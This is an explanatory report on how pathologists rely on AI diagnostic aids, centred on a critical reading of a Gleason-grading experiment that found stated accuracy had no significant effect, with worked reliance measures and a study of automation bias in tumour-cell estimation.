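# Does an AI tool's stated accuracy change how much pathologists rely on it?

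## Pathologists, AI aids, and how reliance is measured

Pathologists are doctors who diagnose disease from tissue. They increasingly read slides with an AI aid, which is software that suggests a diagnosis, grade or measurement but leaves the final decision to the clinician. Developers usually test an AI aid on old cases and publish how often it was right, and clinicians say that this figure decides whether they trust the software. *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, by Meyer, Khademi and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether accuracy information also changes what pathologists do with a suggestion, and it made no significant difference. To interpret that result, a reader needs to know how pathologists grade a tumour, what counts as a right answer, and how researchers measure reliance.

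### Grading a prostate biopsy

Much of the research on AI aids in pathology concerns prostate biopsies, in which a doctor takes thin cores of tissue from the prostate with a hollow needle. A laboratory slices the cores, stains the slices with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin, and mounts them on glass slides. Many laboratories then scan the slides so that the pathologist can read them on a screen. The pathologist looks for cancer and gives any they find a Gleason grade, which depends on how far the tumour has lost the normal structure of the prostate's glands.

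The grade starts from patterns numbered 1 to 5, though pathologists no longer report patterns 1 and 2 on biopsies. In pattern 3 the glands are separate and well formed. In pattern 4 they are fused, poorly formed or sieve-like, and in pattern 5 the tumour grows as strands or single cells. The Gleason score is the sum of the two most common patterns, with the most common written first, so a tumour that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7. If a third, higher pattern is present, it replaces the second. Pathologists then convert the score to one of five grade groups: 3 + 3 is group 1, 3 + 4 is group 2, 4 + 3 is group 3, any score of 8 is group 4, and 9 or 10 is group 5.

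Even specialists disagree about these grades. *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer* (Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the votes of 23 leading specialists on 87 biopsies. On 36 of them (41%), no grade received two-thirds of the votes. The collection deliberately included hard cases, so disagreement in routine work is probably lower. The most common dispute, in 13 of the 36, was between 3 + 3 and 3 + 4. A slice that catches only the edge of a healthy-looking gland can make it resemble a poorly formed one, and the pathologist has to decide which it is. Other disputes were about whether pattern 3 or pattern 4 took up more of the tumour, or whether a small area counted as pattern 5. A later review, *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* (Grobholz, Burn and Prause, 2025), also identifies pattern 4 as the main source of disagreement, and describes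 a study in which pathologists judged areas of pattern 4 to be about half their true size.

Researchers usually express such agreement as a kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two readers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Weighted versions penalise large disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, a gap of two grade groups counts four times as much as a gap of one. According to *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, published kappas for Gleason scoring run from 0.4 to 0.5 among general pathologists and from 0.6 to 0.7 among specialists. The choice of statistic greatly affects how high agreement appears. In *Multinational, Multicenter Evaluation of Prostate Cancer Tissue in Sub-Saharan Africa*, general pathologists matched a specialist's grade exactly in only about 46% of cases, yet the quadratically weighted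 kappa was 0.77 because quadratic weights penalise near misses only lightly.

### What an AI aid adds, and how its accuracy is computed

AI aids in pathology count, flag and grade things (Syrnioti, Polónia and colleagues, 2024, *Human–machine interaction in computational cancer pathology*). *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of an aid that did several of these jobs at once. The aid showed the plain biopsy image beside a copy with Gleason pattern 3 outlined in yellow, pattern 4 in orange and pattern 5 in red. It also gave the percentage of each pattern, a Gleason score and a grade group.

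No laboratory test yields the "true" Gleason grade, so researchers check an AI aid's suggestion against a reference label built from expert opinion. Bulten and colleagues had three specialists grade each biopsy independently. If two agreed and the third was at most one grade group away, the majority grade became the label, unless the three disagreed about whether cancer was present. In the remaining cases, the specialist furthest from the other two saw their scores, without names, and could reconsider. The three then met to discuss any biopsies that were still unresolved. Accuracy in the everyday sense is the share of slides on which the AI aid's answer matches the label, so 80 matches on 100 slides is an accuracy of 80%.

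The label is therefore uncertain when the experts disagree. For one biopsy in the collection of Egevad and colleagues, 54% of the votes were for 3 + 3 and 46% for 3 + 4. Whichever grade becomes the label, an AI aid that suggests the other is counted as wrong, even though about half the panel agrees with it. Over the 36 disputed biopsies, their AI system matched the grade with the most votes 22 times, and its agreement with the experts ranked sixth among 24 observers. The same accuracy figure means something different when many of the slides are disputed than when they are clear-cut.

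### Three things "accuracy" can mean to the person at the screen

Suppose a pathologist opens a biopsy and the AI aid suggests grade group 2. The manufacturer reports in its leaflet that the aid matched expert consensus on 90% of test slides, which is its **stated accuracy**. Over the past month she has learned the consensus grade for 20 slides that she read with the aid, and it was right on 14, so its **observed accuracy** for her is 70%. **Case-level correctness** is whether the suggestion is right for the current slide. Here it is wrong. The consensus would be grade group 1, because the suspicious glands are ordinary ones cut at an angle.

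She knows the 90% and may remember the 70%. She does not know the consensus on this slide, but she can still respond to the error, because the glands are there to inspect and the suggestion may not fit them. Her reliance could thus respond to any one of the three while ignoring the others. A change in the leaflet from 90% to 95% would leave this slide exactly as it was. (A single percentage also merges false alarms with misses, which false discovery and false omission rates keep apart.)

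Experiments can vary each of these separately. A researcher can give two groups different leaflets, or reveal the true answer after each case so participants can see how well the aid performs. Bulten and colleagues withheld all such feedback between their two rounds of reading, so their panel could not count how often the aid matched the reference labels. Case-level correctness is the easiest to control, since the researcher can choose which suggestions will be wrong. In *Knowing About Knowing*, a study of 249 people solving logic problems, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) made the advice correct on four of every six problems.

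### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and researchers normally measure it with a rating scale. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how far a person's decisions follow the AI aid's output. The two can differ. A pathologist with a heavy caseload may follow software she rates poorly, and another may praise it but often overrule it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI advice appropriately.

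People's stated trust in an AI system is only loosely related to how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings on a scale of trust and intention to believe the system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A finding that clinicians say accuracy matters to their trust therefore leaves it largely unclear whether accuracy changes their reliance.

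### Four measures, worked on 20 slides

He and colleagues use four measures of reliance. Two of them, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), come from Schemmer and colleagues (2023). All but the agreement fraction require the reader to give an answer before seeing the AI aid's answer.

In a hypothetical test, two pathologists each read the same 20 cancerous biopsies and decide whether each tumour is in grade group 1 or a higher group. Each pathologist answers alone, sees the AI aid's answer, and then gives a final answer. Because there are only two possible answers, a pathologist and an AI aid that are both wrong about a biopsy must agree.

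| First answer | AI aid | Final answer | Reader A, slides | Reader B, slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 2 |

Both readers were right on 16 of the 20 slides (80%) when working alone, and the AI aid was right on 15 (75%). The readers initially disagreed with the aid on seven slides, shown in the last four rows of the table.

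| Measure | Formula | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI aid ÷ all answers | 18/20 = 90% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI aid's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 5/7 = 71% | 5/7 = 71% |
| RAIR | switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where the reader was first wrong and the AI aid right | 2/3 = 67% | 3/3 = 100% |
| RSR | right answers kept ÷ cases where the reader was first right and the AI aid wrong | 1/4 = 25% | 2/4 = 50% |
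| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ all answers | 15/20 = 75% | 17/20 = 85% |

Reader A agreed with the AI aid on 90% of slides but was less accurate than when working alone. Most of that agreement came from 13 slides on which Reader A and the aid had the same answer anyway. On the slides where they initially differed, Reader A lost three correct answers by switching to the aid's answer and gained two. Reader B had the same agreement and switch fractions but became more accurate with the aid. Neither fraction depends on whether the reader or the aid was right, so these measures can't be used to distinguish the two readers.

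RAIR and RSR are best reported together, because something that raises one may lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples of similar cases raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Average accuracy can hide the same trade-off. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy rose from 63% unaided to 65% with an AI aid, but this average combined a 3-point rise when the advice was right with a 7-point fall when it was wrong.

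These ratios often rest on few cases (Reader A's RSR depends on four slides), and the better the AI aid, the fewer errors there are for calculating RSR. The ratios are also based on how each decision turned out. If an AI aid is right in nine of ten disagreements and the reader has nothing else to go on, following it every time is the best policy, yet the case where the aid is wrong still counts against the reader.

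Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance for this reason. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, which the switch fraction estimates. They divide a decision-maker's losses into those that come from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and those that come from following it on the wrong cases. If each of Reader A's slides holds enough information to determine the right answer, a perfect reader would switch on exactly three slides and finish with 19 right. A reader who had to switch five times, as Reader A did, could still get 17 right. Reader A got 15 right, losing two slides by switching too often and two more by switching on the wrong ones.

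Guo and colleagues suggest that telling people how accurate the AI was on earlier test cases might correct a mistaken belief about how often it is right. Such a figure could lower Reader A's overall rate of switching, but it contains no information about which five slides to switch on.

### Automation bias and anchoring

The three slides on which Reader A abandoned a right answer for a wrong one are instances of automation bias, which means giving up a correct judgement because an automated aid gives a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) counts automation bias this way because an initial correct answer rules out the possibility that the reader would have erred without the aid.

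Many tasks in pathology call for a number, such as the percentage of cells in an image that belong to the tumour. There a reader may move part of the way towards the AI aid's figure. Anchoring is the pull of a numerical judgement towards a number seen beforehand, and Rosbach and colleagues describe a common measure of it, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

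A pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees the AI aid's estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has moved half the distance to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice. A positive weight is not necessarily an error, since averaging two independent estimates is often sensible. Moving from 30% to 40% brings her closer to the true figure if it is 45%, but further from it if it is 25%.

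### Judging first, or seeing the AI aid's output from the start

All the figures computed from the 20 slides depend on knowing what the readers thought before they saw the advice. In the judge-first design, the reader records an answer, sees the AI aid's output and may then revise the answer. This design yields all four measures and links each change of mind to a particular piece of advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it in some form.

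The drawback of a judge-first study is that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice may change how much people rely on it. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, asking people to decide first was one of several techniques that reduced over-reliance. A judge-first study may therefore understate how much pathologists would follow an AI aid whose output is already on the screen when they open the slide.

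Showing the output from the start comes closer to that situation. In *A comprehensive AI model development framework for consistent Gleason grading*, five pathologists graded slides with the AI's markings, scores and tumour percentages already available. This design can measure final accuracy and the agreement fraction. Adding a comparison group that reads the same slides unaided, or with different advice, can show how far the output moves answers on average. But the switch fraction, RAIR and RSR can't be calculated without knowing how each reader would have graded each slide unaided, and a reader who matches the AI may have deferred to it or reached the same answer independently.

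Some pathology studies combine the two by having the same people read the same slides twice, first unaided and later with the AI output visible. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the readings, and Bulten and colleagues at least three months, so that memories of the slides would fade. The unaided answer substitutes for the missing initial judgement, but imperfectly, because pathologists do not always agree with themselves and would have changed some answers on a second reading without any AI aid. Bulten and colleagues added 60 slides that their panel had never seen, to check the effect of reading the others twice. They also asked the pathologists after each case whether the AI aid's prediction had influenced them, which records what the pathologists believed about their own reliance.

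## The Gleason grading experiment

Meyer and colleagues published their experiment in October 2022 in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. In an online survey, 116 practising pathologists, retired pathologists and students each graded 12 prostate biopsies.

### What the participants saw

*Use of artificial intelligence in clinical diagnosis* (2022), a summary in CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists, reports that the researchers divided the 12 slides into three sets of four. Participants graded one set with no help. For another set, they saw a recommended grade, which the researchers said came from an algorithm, and learned nothing else about it. For the remaining set, they saw a recommended grade along with the algorithm's accuracy rate and a description of how it reached its decisions. Every participant graded under all three conditions,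 so the researchers could compare each person's performance across them.

The recommendations came from a mock AI tool that always gave the consensus grade, so all the advice in the experiment was correct.

Meyer and colleagues had three hypotheses. They expected AI recommendations to influence pathologists' decisions. They thought pathologists might rely on the recommendations more when they had information about the algorithm. They also expected that the more pathologists trusted an AI system, the more they would rely on it.

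According to the preprint *Impact of Artificial Intelligence, With and Without Information, on Pathologists’ Decisions*, the researchers marked each answer right or wrong against the "true" grade. They then fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression, which models how the odds of a right answer change from one condition to another. Its random effects account for differences in participants' grading skill and in the difficulty of the slides. They also tested whether the effect of the aid depended on a participant's experience, gender and beliefs about AI.

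The paper's abstract, the preprint's abstract and CAP Today's summary all omit the accuracy rate that participants saw. The result would mean something different if that rate was 75% than if it was 99%.

### Results

Participants graded 92% of slides correctly with the AI aid and 87% without it, a statistically significant difference. Adding the accuracy rate and the description of the algorithm made no significant difference. Participants also decided faster when they had a recommendation. Their reliance correlated with how useful they thought AI was in general, but not with their assessments of this particular tool.

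The results therefore supported the hypothesis that AI advice influences decisions, but not the one about information. The evidence on trust was mixed, because general beliefs about AI correlated with reliance but opinions of this tool did not. According to the preprint, men also graded more accurately than women without the aid, but not with it. An aid that is always right would tend to reduce such differences, since the people who make the most mistakes can improve the most.

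The percentages are easier to judge as counts. If all 116 participants answered every question, each condition produced 464 judgements (116 × 4). The abstract gives a single figure of 92% for the two aided conditions, so the calculations here use 92% for each.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 87% | 92% |
| Correct judgements out of 464 | about 404 | about 427 |
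| Wrong judgements out of 464 | about 60 | about 37 |
| Odds of a correct judgement | 6.7 to 1 | 11.5 to 1 |

The aid was worth about 23 extra correct judgements per condition, or one extra slide for every five participants.

### How much participants relied on the advice

The mock aid always recommended the consensus grade, so an answer agreed with the aid exactly when it was correct. Accuracy and agreement in the aided conditions were therefore both 92%. Most of that agreement involved no reliance on the aid, since participants graded 87% of slides correctly without it.

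Participants could benefit from the aid only in the other 13% of judgements. Accuracy rose by 5 points out of a possible 13, which suggests that participants took the right grade from the aid in about 38% of the cases where they would otherwise have been wrong. This is a rough estimate of RAIR for the whole group. It also estimates the switch fraction, because whenever a participant disagreed with the aid, the participant was wrong and the aid was right. RSR cannot be calculated, because no participant who was right received wrong advice.

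By this estimate, when participants would have been wrong on their own and the aid showed the right grade, they still gave a wrong grade about 62% of the time. They do not appear to have accepted the aid's grades indiscriminately. But the estimate is rough, because participants did not record their own grade before seeing the aid and the comparison assumes that the sets were equally difficult. Sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from about 8% to 69%.

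### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

"No significant difference" means that the data did not clearly separate two conditions. How much this counts against an effect depends on how large an effect the experiment could have detected. For two conditions with 464 judgements each and accuracy near 92%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 464) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

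Even if accuracy were exactly equal in the two aided conditions, the data would be compatible with the information having raised or lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 points. The aid itself raised accuracy by only 5 points, so the information could have added more than half that amount without producing a significant result. If the true effect of the information was 2 points, an experiment of this size would miss it about four times in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,550 judgements per condition, or some 640 participants grading four slides each.

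The margin is even wider for reliance. Only 13% of judgements were open to correction, so a 3.5-point difference in accuracy corresponds to a 27-point difference in the share of errors that participants corrected. If they corrected 38% of errors without the information, the experiment could not clearly distinguish that from 11% or 65% with it. An accuracy figure could therefore have had a large effect on what participants did when they disagreed with the aid while barely changing the overall score.

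Harder slides would have helped more than a modest increase in participants. Suppose the information raised the share of corrected errors by 20 percentage points, from 38% to 58%. With Meyer and colleagues' slides, accuracy would rise by 2.6 points, and the experiment would have about a 35% chance of detecting the change. If participants had graded only 60% of the slides correctly on their own, the same change in behaviour would have raised accuracy by 8 points, and the experiment would have had about an 85% chance of detecting it with the same number of judgements.

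These calculations treat the 464 judgements as independent, but they were not, because each participant made four per condition and everyone assessed the same small set of slides. Comparing participants with themselves can narrow the margin of error by removing stable differences in skill, but differences in how they respond to the information widen it.

The slides are a bigger worry. If everyone saw the same four slides with the information and the same four without it, the effect of the information can't be separated from any difference in difficulty between the two sets. One slide that was 14 points harder than its counterpart would shift a set's average by 3.5 points, which is the whole margin of error. Rotating the slides between conditions would fix this, but recruiting more participants would not. The regression's random effect for slides accounts for some of this uncertainty, but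 four slides per condition provide little data for estimating how much slides vary.

### The odds ratio of 13.30

In the abstract, the odds ratio for the benefit of the aid is 13.30 (P < .01). The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Based on the published percentages, they were 0.92 ÷ 0.08 = 11.5 with the aid and 0.87 ÷ 0.13 = 6.7 without it, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.7.

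Rounding cannot account for the gap between 1.7 and 13.30. Multiplying the unaided odds by 13.30 would give an accuracy of almost 99%, well above the 92% participants achieved.

The type of model could explain part of the gap. A mixed model estimates how the aid changes the odds for a given participant on a given slide, whereas the crude ratio compares averages over all participants and slides. If some judgements are nearly certain to be right and others nearly certain to be wrong, the aid can change the odds on each one considerably but barely change the average. To account for the whole gap, however, variation between participants and slides would have to be enormous, with a standard deviation of about 8 on the log-odds scale by a standard approximation. A judgement one standard deviation easier than average would then have nearly 3,000 times the odds of success.

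The interactions are another possible source. When a model lets the aid's effect vary with gender, experience and beliefs, its main figure for the aid applies only to a participant at the baseline, who might be a woman with a score of zero on the belief scale. Her odds ratio could be far from the average participant's. The adjustment for slide difficulty could also have raised the figure if the aided slides were harder than the unaided ones.

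Neither abstract gives the exact model behind the estimate of 13.30, so the gap remains unexplained. The estimate may also be very imprecise, since a P value just under .01 would be compatible with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9 to 95. The five-percentage-point difference is a safer guide to the size of the benefit, though it was also near the limit of what the sample could detect. A simple comparison of 92% with 87% on 464 judgements each gives a P value of about .01.

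### Whether participants relied on the aid "regardless of accuracy"

Meyer and colleagues interpret their results as suggesting that pathologists are willing to rely on AI "regardless of accuracy or explanations". The experiment supports the narrower claim that pathologists are willing to use advice without knowing how accurate its source is, at least in an online exercise with no real patient. Participants benefited from the advice of an algorithm they knew nothing about. If they had refused to rely on AI without evidence of its accuracy, a bare recommendation should not have affected their grades.

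The experiment could not test the stronger claim that participants would rely on an aid regardless of its accuracy. That would require comparing a poor aid with a good one, but the aid's case-level correctness was 100% in both aided conditions. Participants also had no errors to notice, so observed accuracy could not have changed how much they relied on it.

One of the two aided conditions gave an accuracy figure and the other gave none. People who receive no figure still have some idea of how good such software is likely to be. Suppose a pathologist assumes that a Gleason grading algorithm is right about 90% of the time, and the survey then gives its accuracy as 92%. She has learned almost nothing, so she has no reason to change her behaviour, however much accuracy matters to her. A figure of 60% might have made her far more cautious. Testing this would require at least two groups given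 different figures, as in later experiments with lay participants.

Careful reading could also explain the result. A pathologist who accepts every recommendation has little use for the accuracy figure in the leaflet because she never considers whether the aid might be wrong. One who examines the glands and accepts only recommendations that fit what she sees also has little use for it, because the slide is better evidence. If the aid is always right, the two can give identical answers. Their answers would differ only on slides where the recommendation was wrong, and the experiment had none.

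Meyer and colleagues conclude that the factors influencing reliance in practice differ from the beliefs clinicians express in surveys. *A quantitative study of pathologists’ perceptions towards artificial intelligence-assisted diagnostic system* surveyed 224 pathologists and found that the main reason for distrust was insufficient diagnostic accuracy. But the experiment never gave participants an inaccurate aid, so pathologists who truthfully say in a survey that they would stop using one could still have behaved exactly as the participants did.

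### An accuracy rate and an explanation together

The participants who saw the accuracy rate also saw the description of how the algorithm worked, so the effect of the rate alone is unknown. The rate might have increased reliance while a confusing description reduced it, leaving overall reliance unchanged.

This is a realistic possibility because research has found that the effects of explanations vary. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of clinicians. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the kind of explanation, and complex or incoherent ones could lower trust. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

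*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) covers a larger set of results. Explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, with mixed effects in seven, no significant effect in one and a decrease in another. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 found better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. Many of the explanations in this literature concern a particular image, for instance by highlighting the region that led to a prediction. A general description of an algorithm is less helpful for judging a particular slide, so these counts are only a loose guide to the effect Meyer and colleagues' description might have had.

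A study could separate the effects of the accuracy rate and the description by using four aided conditions: the recommendation alone, with the rate, with the description, and with both. Asking participants afterwards what accuracy rate they had seen would help show whether they had read it. In one study reviewed by Rosenbacke and colleagues, physicians and pharmacists sometimes skipped explanations because they were uninterested, found them redundant or did not want the delay. If participants in an online survey also skipped the information, the lack of an effect would show only that they had not read it.

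### Beliefs about AI and opinions of the tool

The correlations also support Meyer and colleagues' interpretation. If people relied on the aid because they thought it was accurate, those who rated it highly should have relied on it more. According to CAP Today, reliance did not correlate with participants' beliefs about the accuracy and usefulness of the advice, though it did correlate with their beliefs about the clinical potential of AI.

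The experiment could easily have missed a real relationship between these ratings and reliance, because its measure of each participant's reliance was so noisy. Each participant graded eight slides with a recommendation and, at the unaided error rate of 13%, would have got about one of them wrong alone. Reliance was therefore detectable on roughly one slide per participant, and for many participants on none, since someone who could grade all eight correctly unaided would agree with the aid every time whether they relied on it or ignored it.

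The ratings may also have varied little, because all participants saw the same kind of flawless advice and had no bad advice to compare it with. Opinions of the tool would have had more chance to differ, and to affect reliance, if some aids had been good and others poor.

Participants' general beliefs about AI correlated with their reliance on the algorithm, but this does not establish that the beliefs caused the reliance. The experiment varied what participants knew about the algorithm, not those beliefs. Experience with digital pathology, for example, could make a person both more favourable towards AI and quicker to use an on-screen recommendation.

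The faster decisions also have more than one possible explanation. Participants might have saved time by copying the recommended grade without looking closely, or by knowing what to look for and quickly confirming it. Practice could also have contributed if they graded the unaided slides first. Copying would be dangerous with an aid that made mistakes, but this one made none, so copying and checking led to the same correct answers.

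### The slides and the people who graded them

An unaided score of 87% is high for Gleason grading. In a 2020 study by Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, 20 pathologists reviewed 240 biopsies with and without a real AI aid. With the aid, their agreement with subspecialists rose from 70% to 75% across all biopsies, and from 72% to 79% for those in grade group 1. Exact agreement was even lower in the sub-Saharan African study, at about 46%.

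The results probably differed because Meyer and colleagues' slides were easier, though the answer options and scoring method could also have contributed. Using slides with a firm consensus grade makes it easy to judge who is right, but it excludes the disputed cases in which a pathologist most needs to decide how much to rely on an AI aid. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slides on the borderline between 3 + 3 and 3 + 4, where the slide gives the pathologist less to go on and the aid's track record might matter more.

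Both aids produced a gain of five points, but Steiner and colleagues' aid closed about a sixth of the gap between the pathologists and full agreement with the subspecialists, while Meyer and colleagues' closed more than a third. A real aid sometimes leads readers away from a right answer, which offsets part of its benefit. Meyer and colleagues' mock aid was never wrong, so the rise from 87% to 92% probably overstates what software of ordinary quality would have achieved on the same slides.

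CAP Today reports that the researchers recruited participants through an open Facebook group and did not verify their credentials. Some may not have been the pathologists or students they claimed to be, although the high unaided score suggests that most could grade a prostate biopsy. People who volunteer for a survey about AI may also be unusually interested in it or positive about it. The pathologists in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* were also self-selected, and all of them said at the end that they would use the AI aid in all or most of their clinical practice.

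The mixture of pathologists and students matters especially for the stated accuracy, because the two groups may respond to it differently. A student who is unsure of her grading might rely heavily on the aid whatever its stated accuracy, while an experienced pathologist might want to know whether it grades better than she does. An average over both groups could hide this difference, and with 116 participants in total, a comparison of the subgroups would be even less precise than the main result. Meyer and colleagues call for further studies before generalising beyond the task and explanations they tested.

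### How the result changed in the retelling

The phrase "regardless of accuracy or explanations" spread more widely than that caution. The American Medical Informatics Association repeated it when advertising a webinar on Meyer and colleagues' paper to health informatics professionals and students. Its summary of the study did not mention that the advice was always correct. CAP Today described the same result as a lack of effect from "explainability" and drew no conclusion about accuracy.

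Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim in their review, *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*. They wrote that the study, which they called small-scale, "showed that pathologists were willing to trust AI regardless of its accuracy". Meyer and colleagues had written that their results *suggest* a willingness to *rely* on AI. The review changed "suggest" to "showed", replaced reliance, which is a behaviour, with trust, which is an attitude, and left out the students. "Its accuracy" also sounds like the aid's actual performance, which was the same throughout the experiment.

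Zhu and colleagues cite the result as a reason to worry that pathologists will depend too much on AI and lose their diagnostic skills. This experiment is poor evidence for that worry, though it may well prove right. Over-reliance means following an aid when it is wrong, and no participant had the opportunity to do that. Under-reliance was the more common failing, since participants corrected fewer than half of their errors, on a rough estimate from the published percentages. In the same review, Zhu and colleagues recommend telling pathologists about an AI system's common errors and strengths to reduce over-reliance, which would make little sense if pathologists ignored accuracy.

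Syrnioti and colleagues, writing in the same year, were more careful. They reported that participants' reliance was associated more with general beliefs about the usefulness of AI than with the information about the algorithm, without claiming anything about how pathologists would treat an inaccurate aid. But they treated a correlation and an experimental comparison as though both were on the same scale, and the experiment was too imprecise to show that information about an algorithm matters less than a pathologist's general opinion of AI.

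## Pathologists working with an AI that is sometimes wrong

Four other pathology studies used real models that were wrong on some cases, unlike the mock aid in the Gleason experiment, which was always right. We can therefore use them to compare how pathologists treat right and wrong outputs. None of the four gave different groups different accuracy figures, so they are evidence about how pathologists respond to whether each output is correct, not to stated accuracy.

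### Estimating tumour cells

The most detailed evidence comes from Rosbach and colleagues, who asked 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number before many molecular tests, because a test can miss a mutation when the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, requires at least 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist wrongly places a sample above that threshold, the laboratory may report a false negative, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

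Pathologists usually make this estimate by eye, since counting every cell takes too long. It is easy to get wrong because the percentage refers to the number of cells, not the area they cover, and cells differ greatly in size. Inflammatory cells, for instance, are much smaller than the epithelial cells from which breast and bowel cancers grow.

The 20 study images came from three public collections of breast and colorectal cancer images, in which experts had already checked the cell labels. Rosbach and colleagues trained a cell-detection model on one of the breast collections and ran it on all 20 images. It was highly accurate on about half of them but made substantial errors in both directions on the rest, which the researchers attribute to differences between the collections. Because they used a real model, the mistakes were ones that software actually makes.

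Each participant estimated all 20 images unaided, waited two weeks, and then estimated them again with the AI aid. The screen now showed the aid's percentage estimate, along with one cell it had classified as tumour and one it had classified as normal. Participants could also switch on coloured dots marking every cell the aid had detected, to look for cells it had mislabelled. The researchers do not mention showing an overall accuracy figure, and every participant used the same interface.

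For half the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran in the page header. The fastest person in a pilot test had averaged ten seconds per image. After 7.5 seconds, the interface blurred the image and the aid's output, but participants could still submit an estimate after the countdown ended.

The results appeared across three papers. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reported how often the aid led pathologists to abandon right answers. The March 2026 paper added the analyses of anchoring, experience and confidence. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examined errors that the pathologist and the aid shared. Its participants, images and procedure match those of the other two papers, so it appears to report the same experiment, not an independent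 replication.

### The 7% automation bias rate

Estimates were closer to the true percentage on average when participants used the aid. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. The improvement was statistically significant, but everyone worked unaided first, so practice may have contributed to it.

To count automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues treated a percentage estimate as right if it fell on the same side of the 25% threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, the participant had switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. The 38 changes from right to wrong are 7% of the 560 estimates, which is the published automation bias rate.

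By this count, the aid led participants to lose more right answers than they gained, even though it reduced their average error. The two results are compatible. A participant who moves from 70% to 60% when the truth is 55% reduces their error by ten points without crossing the threshold, while one who moves from 22% to 28% when the truth is 20% loses a right answer by moving only six points.

The counts of 29 and 38 do not show that participants followed wrong outputs more readily than right ones. A participant can gain a right answer only after starting with a wrong one. If most first estimates were on the correct side of the threshold, there were many more opportunities to lose a right answer than to gain one. RAIR and RSR would account for this, but they can't be calculated from the published counts, which don't include the number of opportunities of each kind.

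The same problem affects the 7%. Its denominator is every aided estimate, even those where the aid was right and automation bias was impossible. In the earlier example of 20 slides, Reader A lost three right answers, which is 15% of the slides but 75% of the four where that could happen. Suppose Rosbach and colleagues' aid was on the wrong side of the threshold for four of the 20 images, and every participant was right about those four at first. Then the 38 losses would have come from 112 opportunities for automation bias, a rate of 34%. The 7% therefore measures how common automation bias was in this set of images, not the chance that a pathologist gives in to a wrong output.

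Rosbach and colleagues note that their rate is similar to the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties. The similarity is weak evidence of a stable human tendency, because each rate also depends on how often the system was wrong.

Ordinary inconsistency between the two rounds could explain some of the 38 changes. The aided estimates in these cases missed the truth by 23.6 points on average, so many were much more than small shifts across the cutoff. But no group repeated the task unaided, so it is impossible to tell how many of the changes the aid caused.

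The number of lost answers was 19 both with and without the countdown, but the errors in these cases seemed larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that hurried participants relied more on the bad advice. The evidence for this is weak because the errors varied widely and there were only 19 cases in each condition. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +21 points, so the data are compatible with a large effect of time pressure on the size of these errors and also with no effect.

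### How far the estimates moved towards the aid

Most changes of mind in this experiment were adjustments that never crossed 25%. To capture them, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the aided estimate from two numbers, the participant's own first estimate and the aid's percentage:

aided estimate = constant + (own weight × first estimate) + (AI weight × AI percentage)

Across all 560 estimates, participants gave their own earlier judgement a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44, close to an even average of the two. The AI's weight was well above the 30% or so that people typically give to advice in general research on advice-taking.

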